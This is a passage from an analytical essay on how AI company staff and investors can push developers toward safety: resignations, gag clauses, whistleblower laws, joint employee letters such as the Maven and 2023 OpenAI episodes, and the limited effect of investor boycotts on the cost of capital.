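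CBS News' *Anthropic CEO calls for slowdown of AI development amid safety concerns* highlights Amodei's warning that large groups of out-of-control AI agents might seize the internet, possibly within six months. The summer's break-ins are a more obvious source for that fear than a resignation. Coxon may still have affected when Amodei published or how many people paid attention. Showing this would require evidence such as an earlier draft of Amodei's post or an account from someone who helped write it.

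The link is clearer for other reactions. Hubinger and Marks were answering Coxon directly. Senator Bernie Sanders said he agreed with Coxon and would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, though he may have been planning one anyway. If such a bill passed, the resignation would have helped bring about ordinary regulation without any customer or investor acting.

### What keeps staff quiet

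A non-disparagement agreement is a promise not to criticise a company. It is broader than a duty of confidentiality because it can forbid former employees from making criticisms based only on public information. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in *Vox* that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to sign lifelong non-disparagement agreements and to keep the agreements secret. People who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo had refused, although he believed that doing so would cost him about 85% of his family's wealth.

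Altman apologised and said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned shares. The company then released former staff from their promise not to disparage it, unless the promise was mutual. Two months later, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that some of his company's departure agreements had also contained non-disparagement terms, and said Anthropic wouldn't enforce them against people who raised safety concerns.

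OpenAI's secrecy clause did extra damage because it hid the agreements from outsiders, who could otherwise have treated the silence of former staff with suspicion. Without knowing about the agreements, they had no reason to move from the first row of the table to one of the others.

Shares can keep people quiet without any such agreement. AI developers pay staff partly in shares that vest, meaning that employees own them only after a certain period. Coxon told Mills that new Anthropic employees wait six months for their first shares. Someone who is unhappy after five months has a strong reason to stay for one more, and there is usually another batch to wait for after that. Vested shares can also discourage former employees from speaking out, because someone with $10 million of them loses $500,000 if a scandal lowers their value by 5%. Coxon made this point when he said that he no longer gained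 from a higher valuation of Anthropic. The temptation to keep quiet is probably greatest just before a company first sells shares to the public, which both Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to do.

Confidentiality is easier to defend because it protects trade secrets and details of safeguards, but it also makes resignation letters vague. Readers of Sharma's letter can't tell whether he was withholding confidential facts or had no particular incident in mind.

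Staff who share confidential information outside their company risk dismissal. The *Wall Street Journal* reported on 1 October 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers. They had allegedly given confidential information to an outside AI safety organisation, according to Sinkewicz's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (2026). OpenAI told CBS News that they had mishandled sensitive information and broken "the trust essential to our work". It also said that it had dismissed them for how they handled the material, not for reporting safety problems, according to the Chinese business outlet 第一财经's *OpenAI安全系统团队负责人辞职* (2026).

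The public can't judge whether this was fair. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026) notes that OpenAI had not said what the information was or who received it, and found no statement from the researchers. Joshua Achiam, who had left OpenAI in July, agreed that safety researchers shouldn't be free to disclose any technical secret, but argued that the kind of information mattered a great deal. Disclosing a method for training better models is very different from disclosing evidence that a safety test had failed. Until OpenAI explains which of these the information was closer to, its remaining staff may assume the worst and share less, even where the company wouldn't object.

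### What the law protects

Whistleblower laws protect some people who report wrongdoing from dismissal and other retaliation. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has the most specific rules for AI developers. It bars developers from punishing certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53. Developers also can't use contracts to prevent these reports. The largest developers must provide an internal channel for anonymous reports and give each person who uses it monthly updates on the investigation.

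Senator Chuck Grassley and a bipartisan group introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. As introduced, the bill would apply nationwide and cover contractors. It would protect reports of serious dangers even when the developer had broken no law, which matters because much of what worries AI researchers is legal. Without such a law, federal protection depends on what an employee reports. An employee who tells the securities regulator that a developer misled its investors has some protection, but one who reports that a lawful test was far too short may have none.

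The European Union's whistleblower directive has covered violations of the AI Act since August 2026, and the EU's AI Office runs a confidential reporting channel.

| Law or bill | Who has protection | What they can report | Who can receive the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents | Specific, substantial danger from a catastrophic risk; violations of SB 53 | The state attorney general, federal authorities, and people inside the company who can act on it |
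| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (as introduced) | Current and former employees and contractors | Violations of federal law, security weaknesses, and failures to respond to serious dangers | Federal officials, Congress, and people inside the company |
| EU directive and AI Act | Workers, including contractors and former staff | Violations of the AI Act | The company and public authorities; the public in limited cases, such as imminent danger |

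SB 53's definition of an employee probably covers a safety tester, but it may not cover an engineer on another team who happens to see an alarming result. The EU's definition is broader but may not be much help to a researcher in San Francisco whose employer and contract are both American.

These laws support ordinary regulation more than market pressure. SB 53 protects a researcher who warns the attorney general, but it doesn't list journalists, customers or outside safety groups among the people who can receive a protected report. A researcher who gives the same document to an independent safety organisation may therefore lose their job. The laws also offer little to someone like Coxon, whose complaint was about the industry's direction. He could complain publicly because he was willing to leave and wasn't revealing secrets.

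### The case against leaving

Every resignation removes a critic from inside the company, a problem Hirschman described in schools. OpenAI's experience in 2024 fits it well. When Leike and Brundage left, OpenAI broke up their teams. Rosie Campbell, a safety researcher who resigned later that year, cited a change in the company's culture since so many important colleagues had left, according to TweakTown's *OpenAI safety researcher quits amid safety concerns about a human-level AI*. Her case suggests that departures can cause more departures by leaving the remaining critics more isolated.

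Staff who resign usually reply that they had little influence left to lose. If Superalignment never got its computing power while Leike was there to ask for it, he might not have saved the team by staying. Campbell thought she could do more to protect people from outside OpenAI. Robinson, who had helped write the company's rules, similarly argued that the push for safety would have to come from outside. Both had an obvious reason to think well of a decision they had already made, but they also knew better than anyone how often their advice had changed something.

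Hubinger and Marks stayed at Anthropic and publicly confirmed some of Coxon's claims. This gave outsiders better evidence than Coxon could have provided alone and kept two critics inside the company. It works only while the employer tolerates it, and employees at a less tolerant developer might have to choose between keeping their jobs and speaking publicly.

An employee can also resign only once, and what they know about the company soon goes out of date. Robinson could describe how OpenAI handled an alarm in 2026, but he won't be there to see how it handles the next one. Resigning therefore makes more sense for someone whose advice managers already ignore and who has something specific to reveal than for someone who can still delay a release.

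## Staff who stay and act together

A developer can often replace an employee who resigns alone, but employees who threaten to leave together can keep their jobs and still make it face a loss that it could not repair by hiring.

Employees who are easy to replace individually can be hard to replace as a group. Suppose a developer has 800 technical staff and can hire and train 20 good replacements a month. One departure would hardly affect it, but if 600 people left at once, replacing them would take two and a half years, even if candidates were still keen to join a company that had just lost most of its technical staff.

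It is hard to get employees to join in. Suppose a safer release policy is worth $20,000 to each employee, signing a letter demanding it costs each signatory an average of $2,000 in lost promotions, and each extra signature raises the chance of success by one percentage point. An employee who signs gains $200 on average and loses $2,000, so a selfish employee would leave the signing to colleagues, even though each would be $18,000 better off if they all signed and got the policy.

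A sign-up threshold makes signing less risky. The organisers might keep all names secret until 400 people have signed, and delete the list if too few do. If the company is willing to dismiss five signatories, each signatory has a 50% chance of losing their job in a group of ten, but only a 1.25% chance in a group of 400. An employee who expects 400 others to sign may still be tempted to stay out, but the lower risk may persuade people with fairly mild convictions to join.

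Anonymity also protects signatories. More than 1,000 Amazon employees anonymously signed a letter criticising the company's approach to AI (Paoli, 2025, *More than 1,000 Amazon employees sign open letter*). But managers can't tell whether an anonymous signatory would be hard to replace, and everyone has to trust the organisers' claim that the signatories are real employees.

Letters also let employees find out how many colleagues agree with them. An engineer who thinks she is the only objector will probably keep quiet, even if half her department privately agrees with her.

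Staff of AI developers have tried joint action on very different terms:

| Action | Signatories | What they wanted | Threat to leave | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven letter, 2018 | About 3,000 at Google | An end to Google's work on a military AI project | Some threatened to resign, and several did | Google let the contract lapse |
| OpenAI staff letter, 2023 | 747 of 770 | The board's resignation and Sam Altman's return | Yes, to join Microsoft | Altman returned and most of the board left |
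| "We Will Not Be Divided", 2026 | Nearly 1,000 at Google and OpenAI | Refusal of two military uses of AI | None in the letter | Both companies signed Pentagon deals; OpenAI promised to renegotiate parts of its own |
| "Pacing the Frontier", 2026 | 1,171 at several developers | US government support for ways to slow automated AI development | None | Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it |

### Project Maven

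Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google's part in it became public in March 2018, and about 3,000 employees signed an open letter against it in April. In June, Google announced that it wouldn't renew the contract and published AI principles (Belfield, 2020, *Activism by the AI Community*). These included a pledge not to develop AI for weapons. In October, Google also dropped out of the bidding for a Pentagon cloud-computing contract.

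Belfield suggests that Google's managers and the government thought they had to agree only with each other and weren't prepared for employees to act as a third party with a veto.

The victory had limits. Amazon and Microsoft took over the drone work, according to *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026), so the Pentagon could still buy what Google's staff had stopped their employer from providing. Google removed the weapons pledge from its website in February 2025.

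Employees also had to organize afresh against each new project. Two months after the Maven decision, they learned that Google was secretly building a censored search engine for China. Two of them wrote that fighting one dubious project after another was "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole". The year's largest protest, a walkout by 20,000 employees and contractors, was over sexual harassment, which affected them much more directly than Maven's analysis of drone footage did.

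### OpenAI in November 2023

OpenAI's staff made a far stronger threat five years later. On Friday 17 November 2023, the nonprofit board that controlled the company dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, announcing that he had not been consistently candid with the directors. Helen Toner, one of the four directors responsible, later testified that the reason was a pattern that included dishonesty and resistance to the board's oversight, rather than any single cause. Fortune (2026) reports that Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and another of the four, had written a memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying".

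Greg Brockman, the company's president, quit within hours. So did Jakub Pachocki, the head of research, and several other researchers.

Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had no seat on the board and learned of the decision only minutes before Altman did. By Saturday evening, its lawyers had prepared a new subsidiary that could employ Altman and anyone who followed him. Microsoft put the cost of absorbing OpenAI's team at roughly $25 billion, or more than $32 million for each of the 770 employees, according to court documents that GeekWire examined. That was enough to match the pay and unvested shares that employees would otherwise lose. On Sunday night, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that the company was ready to hire Altman and key members of his team.

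OpenAI's employees also had a more immediate reason to want Altman back. Thrive Capital, a venture capital firm, was about to lead a purchase of employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Clark, Holmes and Victor reported in *OpenAI’s $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing* that the dismissal put the sale in doubt. Thrive reportedly put the deal on hold within hours and suggested that the sale would go ahead only if Altman returned. The investors planned to buy up to $1 billion of stock, and possibly more. If employees had sold $1 billion of stock, they would have received an average of $1.3 million each.

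On Monday, employees published a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman. About 500 people, already a majority, had signed at the outset, according to Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns*. By the end of the day, 747 of 770 employees, or 97%, had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Sutskever also signed, and later testified that he had changed sides to try to keep the company from being destroyed.

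The remaining directors held out at first, while investors kept pressing for Altman's return. On Tuesday, Altman negotiated over a new board and consulted Microsoft's executives about the candidates. Nadella and his chief technology officer rejected some candidates by text message. Altman was chief executive again that night, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board. Heeter and Clark reported in *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns* that the share sale was soon set to go ahead again.

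This is the clearest example of what AI staff can do together. The directors had the legal authority to dismiss Altman, but they couldn't keep him out when nearly all the company's employees were prepared to leave.

It is hard to say how much of this power belonged to the staff alone. Nadella testified that he offered the jobs because employees were planning to quit en masse and he didn't want competitors to recruit them. Toner testified that the offer "significantly increased the credibility of employees' threats", according to Luciano-Adams (2026), in *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*. Without a wealthy investor willing to match their shares, many of the 747 might have hesitated.

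Employees didn't necessarily sign out of loyalty to Altman either. Some presumably wanted to save the share sale or their jobs, and Toner has said that many feared retaliation if they didn't support him. By Monday evening, refusing to sign was probably riskier than signing, whereas joining a collective action is usually riskier than staying out.

The result was not obviously good for safety either. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) notes that an independent review later found that a breakdown in trust, rather than concern about safety, had led to the dismissal. But the directors who left had been the company's main check on its chief executive, and at the trial they also cited worries about the company's safety procedures. Nadella, who helped vet their successors, testified that he had mostly proposed general business leaders because he "didn't think the challenge was safety".

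In 2023, the employees' demand also protected their shares. Demanding that OpenAI delay a profitable model would put their own money at risk, and investors would probably oppose them. The 97% figure shows how much power a united staff has, but it is weak evidence of how many would unite over safety.

### Joint letters across companies

When Google gave up its drone work, other companies took it. Employees can try to prevent this by organising across several companies, as some did in February 2026. The Pentagon wanted AI developers to allow "all lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to let the government use its Claude model for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon was also negotiating with Google and OpenAI.

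Employees of those two companies then published "We Will Not Be Divided", which urged their leaders to refuse the same uses. They wrote that the government was trying to make each company afraid that the other would give in, and that this would work only "if none of us know where the others stand" (quoted in Reece, 2026).

More than 200 people had signed the open letter by 27 February, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* reports a later total of more than 450, including almost 400 Google employees. It says about half of all signatories were anonymous, though the organisers had verified them all. The count eventually reached nearly 1,000.

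The companies gave in anyway. After negotiations with Anthropic collapsed, the government cancelled Anthropic's contracts and labelled it a "supply-chain risk". OpenAI signed its own Pentagon deal within hours. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's hardware and robotics work, resigned in protest, and some customers boycotted ChatGPT. Altman apologised for the deal, which he called "sloppy and opportunistic", and said OpenAI would renegotiate parts of it.

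The letter was a partial success, but its share of the credit is unclear because employees, customers and a senior resignation were all putting pressure on OpenAI at the same time. Only about 50 or 60 of the first 450 signatories worked at OpenAI, which has about 4,500 employees this year. The total number of signatories later doubled, but even if the number from OpenAI doubled too, it would be less than 3% of the staff.

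Google signed a deal in late April, on terms that legal experts considered more permissive than OpenAI's. Close to 600 employees had signed another letter by the time news of the likely deal leaked, and about 1,000 had by early May. Nolan (2026) reports in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* that Google told staff it "proudly" works with the US military.

Even if Google and OpenAI had both refused, the Pentagon could have turned to xAI, which had accepted similar terms. A joint refusal works only if enough suppliers join that any remaining ones would be a poor substitute.

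"Pacing the Frontier" had much broader support among developers, partly because it required little of them. It appeared on 28 July 2026 with 1,134 signatures and soon had 1,171. The signatories warned that automated AI research might accelerate progress beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They asked only that the US government support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to slow such research deliberately. They didn't ask anyone to slow down yet (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*).

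The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Anthropic employees who signed were agreeing with their chief executive, so signing took little courage and is weak evidence of how Anthropic behaves. The signatories also didn't threaten to do anything if a developer endorsed the letter and changed nothing.

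They also wrote that each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. If so, staff who forced one developer to pause might mainly help its rivals, and the developer would resist them for that reason. Employees who believe this will prefer ordinary regulation, which binds everyone. These employees can still press their own employer to do things that don't depend on its rivals, such as testing its monitoring properly.

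The letter may still help voluntary action by making shared worries public. John Schulman, now chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed partly to establish "common knowledge" that developers might need to coordinate. He also wanted them to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved. A manager who knows that senior people at rival companies share her concerns has less reason to assume those rivals would exploit a pause.

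### What has happened to the conditions for staff power

Belfield tried to explain why AI workers won several disputes between 2013 and 2019. He took five conditions for successful bargaining from research on trade unions and judged that four favoured AI workers. Most of these conditions have changed since then.

| Condition | Belfield's view in 2020 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| The company's products | Favourable: products need constant upkeep, and companies that sell to the public care about its opinion | OpenAI faced a customer boycott over its Pentagon deal, but Google's deal drew less attention |
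| The structure of bargaining | Unfavourable: few unions and many confidentiality agreements | Still few unions; Google has closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network |
| Reliance on skilled staff | Favourable: companies couldn't easily find replacements or run with a skeleton crew | Still true of leading researchers, but AI now does more of the work |
| The labour market | Favourable, though universities were training more people | Far higher pay for top researchers and far fewer openings for new graduates |
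| Commitment to joint action | Fairly strong, though a larger workforce might be less united | Large letters across companies, but small shares of each company's staff |

Belfield's evidence for commitment included a small British survey in which 16% of people working in AI had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5% of all technology workers. He identified the supply of talent and the unity of the workforce as the main uncertainties. He was right to worry about both, although he didn't predict that star researchers would have more bargaining power than in 2020 while new graduates would have much less.

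He also described AI researchers as an "epistemic community", a network of experts whose shared knowledge gives them authority with policymakers. They can use this authority without threatening to leave. "Pacing the Frontier" relies almost entirely on this authority, which may be why chief executives were comfortable signing.

The labour market alone can't explain why Google responded differently in 2018 and 2026. By 2026, several competitors had already accepted the Pentagon's terms, and Google had seen the government punish Anthropic for refusing them. Refusal had become much riskier, so the same pressure from staff would have achieved less. Google had also learned from Maven. A former employee who resigned over that project told Nolan that the company's crackdown on internal communication had made organising harder. According to a researcher at Google DeepMind, many staff didn't know about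 the new deal.

### Is the power of AI staff running out?

A threat to leave loses its force if AI can do the work of the people making it. The DeepMind researcher told Nolan that automation was already making it harder to mount the kind of resistance that ended Google's part in Maven. On this view, staff should use their power soon.

AI is doing a growing share of the work. Anthropic estimates that AI has almost doubled the speed of the company's research, and *Pacing the Frontier* says that leading companies think they could be close to automating AI research. But faster research doesn't by itself make people replaceable. That depends on whether AI makes researchers more productive or works without them.

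Suppose a developer has 1,000 researchers, each of whom produces one unit of research a year without AI, and 700 of them leave.

| What AI does | Output before | Output after | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,000 | 300 | 70% |
| Doubles what each researcher produces | 2,000 | 600 | 70% |
| Adds 1,000 units on its own | 2,000 | 1,300 | 35% |
| Adds 9,000 units on its own | 10,000 | 9,300 | 7% |

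Research is twice as fast in both the second and third rows, but staff have twice as much bargaining power in the second row as in the third. If research speeds up nearly twofold, staff may therefore have lost half their power or none of it.

Hiring gives some indication of which is closer to the truth. Anthropic has been hiring far more researchers and engineers than it loses, and even Google DeepMind still hires more than it loses. Companies wouldn't be recruiting so heavily if AI could already do these jobs alone. But hiring could slow quickly once AI can, and people whose work AI can already do may lose their influence years before the leading researchers do.

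A joint departure may also hurt a developer less as its models become able to do more of its research, because the staff can't take the models with them. In 2023, much of what made OpenAI valuable was the knowledge of employees who could have moved to Microsoft.

If automation eventually leaves 50 people directing most of a developer's research, those 50 could organise a joint refusal far more easily than 1,000 could. But the company could also more easily select them for loyalty and pay them extremely well, so it isn't clear that they would want to refuse.

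If staff power is temporary, it matters whether a company can later withdraw its concessions. Google's 2018 pledge on weapons lasted less than seven years because the company could withdraw it at will. Employees would have more lasting protection from a contract term letting them refuse military work without losing pay, or from a binding agreement letting outside evaluators delay a release.

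## Investors who withhold or withdraw money

An investor who objects to an AI developer's conduct can refuse to buy new shares or sell existing ones. A company raises money only when it issues new shares. Selling existing shares takes no money from the developer, because another investor pays for them, so the seller has to hope that a lower share price hurts the company indirectly. Berk and van Binsbergen (2025) argue in *The Impact of Impact Investing* that selling is unlikely to make shareholders more demanding, since the buyer probably cares less about the company's conduct than the seller did. If selling has any effect, it is probably to make raising money more expensive for the company.

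### How a boycott could raise the cost of capital

A company's cost of capital is the return investors require to fund it. Heinkel, Kraus and Zechner (2001), in *The Effect of Green Investment on Corporate Behavior*, modelled how a boycott by investors could raise it. When some investors refuse to hold polluting companies' shares, the others have to hold more of them. They will bear the extra risk only if the shares are cheaper and so offer a higher expected return.

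Suppose ten equally wealthy investors each own a tenth of a careless AI developer. They expect it to be worth $110 million in a year, but because this is uncertain they value it at only $100 million today, which gives them an expected return of 10%. Two then sell on principle, leaving each of the other eight with an eighth of the company, 25% more than before. If the discount they want for the risk also rises by 25%, from $10 million to $12.5 million, the company's price falls to $97.5 million and the expected return rises to 12.8%.

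A project that would earn 11% was worth funding before the boycott but isn't afterwards, so the company grows more slowly. The company may also reform to win back the two investors. If a safeguard lowered the company's expected value by $2 million and both investors returned, the company would be worth $98 million, slightly more than under the boycott. If the safeguard cost $3 million, the company would do better to accept the boycott.

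The result depends on how much money the boycotters control. Using figures they considered realistic, Heinkel and colleagues calculated that green investors would need more than 20% of all funds before any polluting company reformed. Evidence at the time suggested they had at most 10%.

### Why the effect may be tiny

The example exaggerates the effect because the investors own only one company. Real investors can buy the shares that others shun and sell similar ones, which leaves their overall risk almost unchanged. Berk and van Binsbergen estimate how much a boycott then adds to the cost of capital of the shunned companies, compared with other companies:

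increase in cost of capital ≈ MRP × V × γ/(1 − γ) × (1 − ρ²)

| Term | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| MRP | Market risk premium: the extra return investors expect from shares compared with a riskless investment | 6% |
| V | The shunned companies' share of the stock market's total value | 27% |
| γ | The share of investors' wealth that takes part in the boycott | 2% |
| ρ | The correlation between the returns of shunned companies and other companies, where 1 means that they move together exactly | 0.93 |

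With these values, the increase is 0.06 × 0.27 × (0.02/0.98) × (1 − 0.93²), which Berk and van Binsbergen give as 0.44 basis points, or 0.0044 percentage points. A company that raised $1 billion would have to earn about $44,000 more a year for its investors, and hardly any company would cancel a project over that amount.

The effect is so small partly because the boycotters have little money and partly because the two groups of shares are such good substitutes. If their returns were unrelated, ρ would be 0 and the boycott would add 3.3 basis points, more than seven times as much. Industry groups that represent impact investors give the highest estimate of γ, about 33%, which would raise the original figure to about 11 basis points. Berk and van Binsbergen conclude that boycotters would need over 80% of the market to have a significant effect.

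The paper also found that when a company joined an index of socially responsible US companies, its actual share price rose by an average of 0.24%, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

The formula assumes that everyone outside the boycott is ready to buy the shunned shares. Cheng, Jondeau and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Impact of Green Investors on Stock Prices* that this is unrealistic, because many funds passively track a broad index and don't buy more of a company when others sell it. If green investors own 15% of the market and 90% of the remaining money is passive, only 8.5% of the market's money is available to buy what they sell. On assumptions like these, Cheng and colleagues estimate that a boycott would raise the most polluting companies' cost of capital by 18 to 24 basis points and lower their share prices by 2.8% to 6.3%. If green investors' share grew to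 30%, the cost of capital would rise by 41 to 49 basis points.

Those estimates are far larger than Berk and van Binsbergen's, but still less than half a percentage point. Findings on actual returns vary more widely. According to Cheng and colleagues, one study found that alcohol, tobacco and gaming shares earned an extra 2.5 percentage points a year, while another found that the boycott of companies doing business in apartheid South Africa only weakly affected their share prices.

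A boycott of one AI developer would cover much less than a quarter of the stock market, which reduces its effect, but the developer's shares would probably be more volatile and less closely correlated with other shares, which increases it. Berk and van Binsbergen's full formula accounts for volatility by multiplying the result by the square of the shunned shares' volatility relative to the market's. Suppose the developer makes up 3% of the market, its shares are twice as volatile as the market, the correlation is 0.6, and investors with 10% of all wealth refuse to hold it. The boycott would then add about 5 basis points to the developer's cost of capital, or about $50 million a year on $100 billion of new capital. Avoiding that cost might justify a modest safeguard but probably not a long delay to an important model.

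### Boycott, reward or pay

Broccardo, Hart and Zingales (2022) ask in *Exit versus Voice* whether self-interested investors would join a boycott. One of their examples is the chemical company DuPont, which in 1984 chose to release a toxic substance into the Ohio River rather than spend $19 million to burn it. The pollution did an estimated $350 million of harm.

If DuPont's shareholders had voted on the incinerator, someone with a diversified portfolio of $500,000 in today's money would have lost about 19 cents by supporting it, so even a very slight concern for other people would have been enough reason to vote yes. But a family that owned about 20% of the company would have lost $3.8 million. Large shareholders can therefore be worse for the public than small ones, because they bear more of the cost of a safeguard.

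A boycott requires much more concern for others, since each boycotter gives up some profit for a small effect on the company. Broccardo and colleagues calculate that if every company faced DuPont's choice, nobody would boycott unless some investors valued a dollar of other people's welfare at 4 cents or more of their own money. They conclude that voice works better than exit if most investors care even slightly about others, and that exit works better if most don't care at all. Their model assumes that everyone knows how much harm a company does, which nobody knows for advanced AI. It also assumes that shareholders can outvote management, which they can't do when founders control the votes.

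In *Exit or Voice?*, Saint-Jean (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from the holdings and votes of US mutual funds. Pressing for change as a shareholder was generally effective, while threatening to sell worked mainly at companies where the chief executive's wealth depended heavily on the share price.

A company also has no reason to improve if investors will shun it whatever it does. Edmans, Levit and Schneemeier compare blanket exclusion to paying a manager a flat salary. Their paper *Socially Responsible Divestment* (2024) considers the alternative of buying shares in a harmful industry, but only in companies that have taken steps to reduce the harm. These purchases raise the share price and so reward managers for reform, but they also help a company that is still harmful to expand.

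Rewarding reform is the better strategy when reform prevents much of the harm. Edmans and colleagues suggest that rewarding reform may suit fossil fuels, since oil companies can develop clean energy, and that exclusion may suit controversial weapons, which are hard to make less harmful. People who worry about AI disagree about which of these AI resembles. An investor who thinks better testing and security would remove most of the danger should buy shares in the developers that adopt them. One who thinks any company building more capable models is dangerous, however careful it is, should avoid all such companies.

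Investors can find it hard to make a credible promise to reward reform. Once a developer has added the safeguard, an investor who cares only about reducing harm no longer has a reason to buy its shares, because the money would help it grow. Managers who expect this won't reform. An investor who also wants to make money is more believable, so some interest in profit can make responsible investment more effective. In another version of the model, Edmans and colleagues find that more disclosure can also discourage reform. If share prices reflect the cost of a reform more fully, managers who care about the share price have less reason to undertake it.

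Investors could also pay for the safeguard themselves. In *A Theory of Socially Responsible Investment*, Oehmke and Opp (2024) assume that a company can always get money from investors who care only about profit, so a boycott achieves nothing. A responsible fund that only wants to keep its own portfolio clean also achieves nothing, because it invests in companies that would have been clean anyway. To change a company's conduct, the fund has to consider what the company would do without its money and accept a lower return in exchange for cleaner production.

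Suppose a developer can offer investors a 12% return without a safeguard and 9% with it. Ordinary investors want 12%. A safety fund could accept 9% on condition that the developer adopts the safeguard, and so pay for the safeguard by earning less. On this reasoning, the fund may do more good by investing in a careless developer that will change than in a careful one that would adopt the safeguard anyway.

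Such a fund may struggle to attract money, because everyone enjoys the safer world whether or not they accepted the 9%. *Are Socially Responsible Funds Viable?* (Dasgupta, Jenter and colleagues, 2026) finds that funds that pay to clean up companies can't survive in a model where investors decide only once. Over a longer period, such funds can profit by buying companies that boycotters avoid and then cleaning them up, so a boycott that does little by itself may still help another fund reform the company.

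Making it harder for a careless company to raise money could make it more careless. Hartzmark and Shue (2026) find in *Counterproductive Sustainable Investing* that polluting companies do more environmental harm when their financing costs rise, while cheaper financing hardly changes how already-green companies behave. An AI developer short of money might similarly cut safety tests before it cut training for its next product.

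### Why investors underprice catastrophe

Investors who care only about returns still have a reason to avoid developers that might cause expensive accidents. But shareholders have limited liability, so they can lose only what they invested. If the damage from an accident exceeds the company's value, other people bear the rest.

Suppose a developer is worth $100 billion and has a 1% chance of causing a serious accident. A $2 billion safeguard would remove the risk. If the accident happens, courts make the company pay for the harm until it has nothing left.

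| Harm from the accident | Expected harm | Shareholders' expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $0.1 billion | $0.1 billion |
| $100 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| $1 trillion | $10 billion | $1 billion |
| $10 trillion | $100 billion | $1 billion |

The safeguard is clearly worth its cost if the accident would do $1 trillion of harm or more. But the shareholders' expected loss is never more than $1 billion, so paying $2 billion for the safeguard would lower their average return even if the accident would do $10 trillion of harm. They may be well informed about the risk. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* that Anthropic tells prospective shareholders its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Investors can believe this and still find the shares attractive, because most of the harm from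 a catastrophe would not reduce their returns.

Tomei and colleagues hope that investors will direct money towards safer AI companies through due diligence, the checks an investor makes before committing money. They propose valuing AI investments with the formula

RAV = E(X) − λ·σ(X)

RAV is the risk-adjusted value, and E(X) is the expected financial return, averaged over all possible outcomes. The standard deviation, σ(X), measures how widely the outcomes vary, and λ measures how much the investor dislikes that variation.

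In the example, a sole shareholder without the safeguard would have a 99% chance of holding $100 billion and a 1% chance of holding nothing. In billions of dollars, E(X) is 99 and σ(X) is about 9.95. If λ is 0.05, the risk-adjusted value is about 98.5. With the safeguard, the shareholder is certain to have 98, so the risk-adjusted value is higher without it. A shareholder with λ above about 0.1 would choose the safeguard, so a dislike of risk can make investors more careful than they appear in the table.

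But the formula gives the same answer whether the accident would do $100 billion of harm or $10 trillion, because the owner loses everything in both cases and X is identical. If X included the full $10 trillion, E(X) would fall to 0, σ(X) would rise to about 995, and the risk-adjusted value would be about −50. An investor who wants to make money has no financial reason to include harm to other people, and Tomei and colleagues acknowledge that E(X) leaves out these externalities unless the investor adds them. They also expect investors to underestimate both λ and σ(X) during periods of hype about AI.

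Diversification further weakens the effect of risk aversion. An investor with shares in 500 companies loses little if one of them fails, and so has less reason to care about that company's σ(X) than the formula implies.

Due diligence is therefore most useful for harms that the company could afford to pay for. An investor has good reason to ask whether a model leaks customers' data or gives illegal advice, since lawsuits and lost contracts would reduce the investor's return. The investor has much less reason to pay a specialist to find out whether the chance of a trillion-dollar accident is 1% or 0.1%.

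### Funds that own a share of everything

Some large funds own shares in almost every listed company. According to the universal-owner argument, such a fund should care about the harm one company does to other companies, because it owns shares in those too.

Suppose a fund owns 1% of every listed company, and $4 trillion of the harm from a $10 trillion accident would fall on companies other than the developer. If the accident happens, the fund loses 1% of that $4 trillion and 1% of the $100 billion developer, or $41 billion. With a 1% chance of the accident, its expected loss is $410 million. The fund's share of the safeguard's cost is only $20 million, so it should want the developer to adopt the safeguard even if the fund's managers and clients are completely selfish.

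The argument covers only harm that reaches the fund's other investments. Broccardo and colleagues don't dispute that such funds take some externalities into account, but they leave this out of their model because they are also interested in harm to people who aren't investors. If an AI-designed disease killed many people in a poor country with few listed companies, the fund might lose very little. It loses almost nothing when someone uses a model to make a fake nude picture of a classmate. The fund also can't lose more than its whole portfolio, which would be a very small part of the harm in a catastrophe that killed everyone.

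Owning shares across the whole market can also give a fund a reason to want faster development. If AI raises profits across the economy, a month's delay to a new model costs the fund money at hundreds of companies. A fund with 1% of the market also pays the whole cost of its campaign for a safeguard, while other investors receive most of the financial benefit. Its managers may have little personal reason to campaign if their clients judge them against the market average, because a disaster that hits every fund doesn't make theirs look worse.

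An index fund would find it hard to carry out a threat to sell, since its purpose is to hold shares of the companies in the index. It would have to rely mostly on persuasion and shareholder votes.

### The supply of money to AI developers

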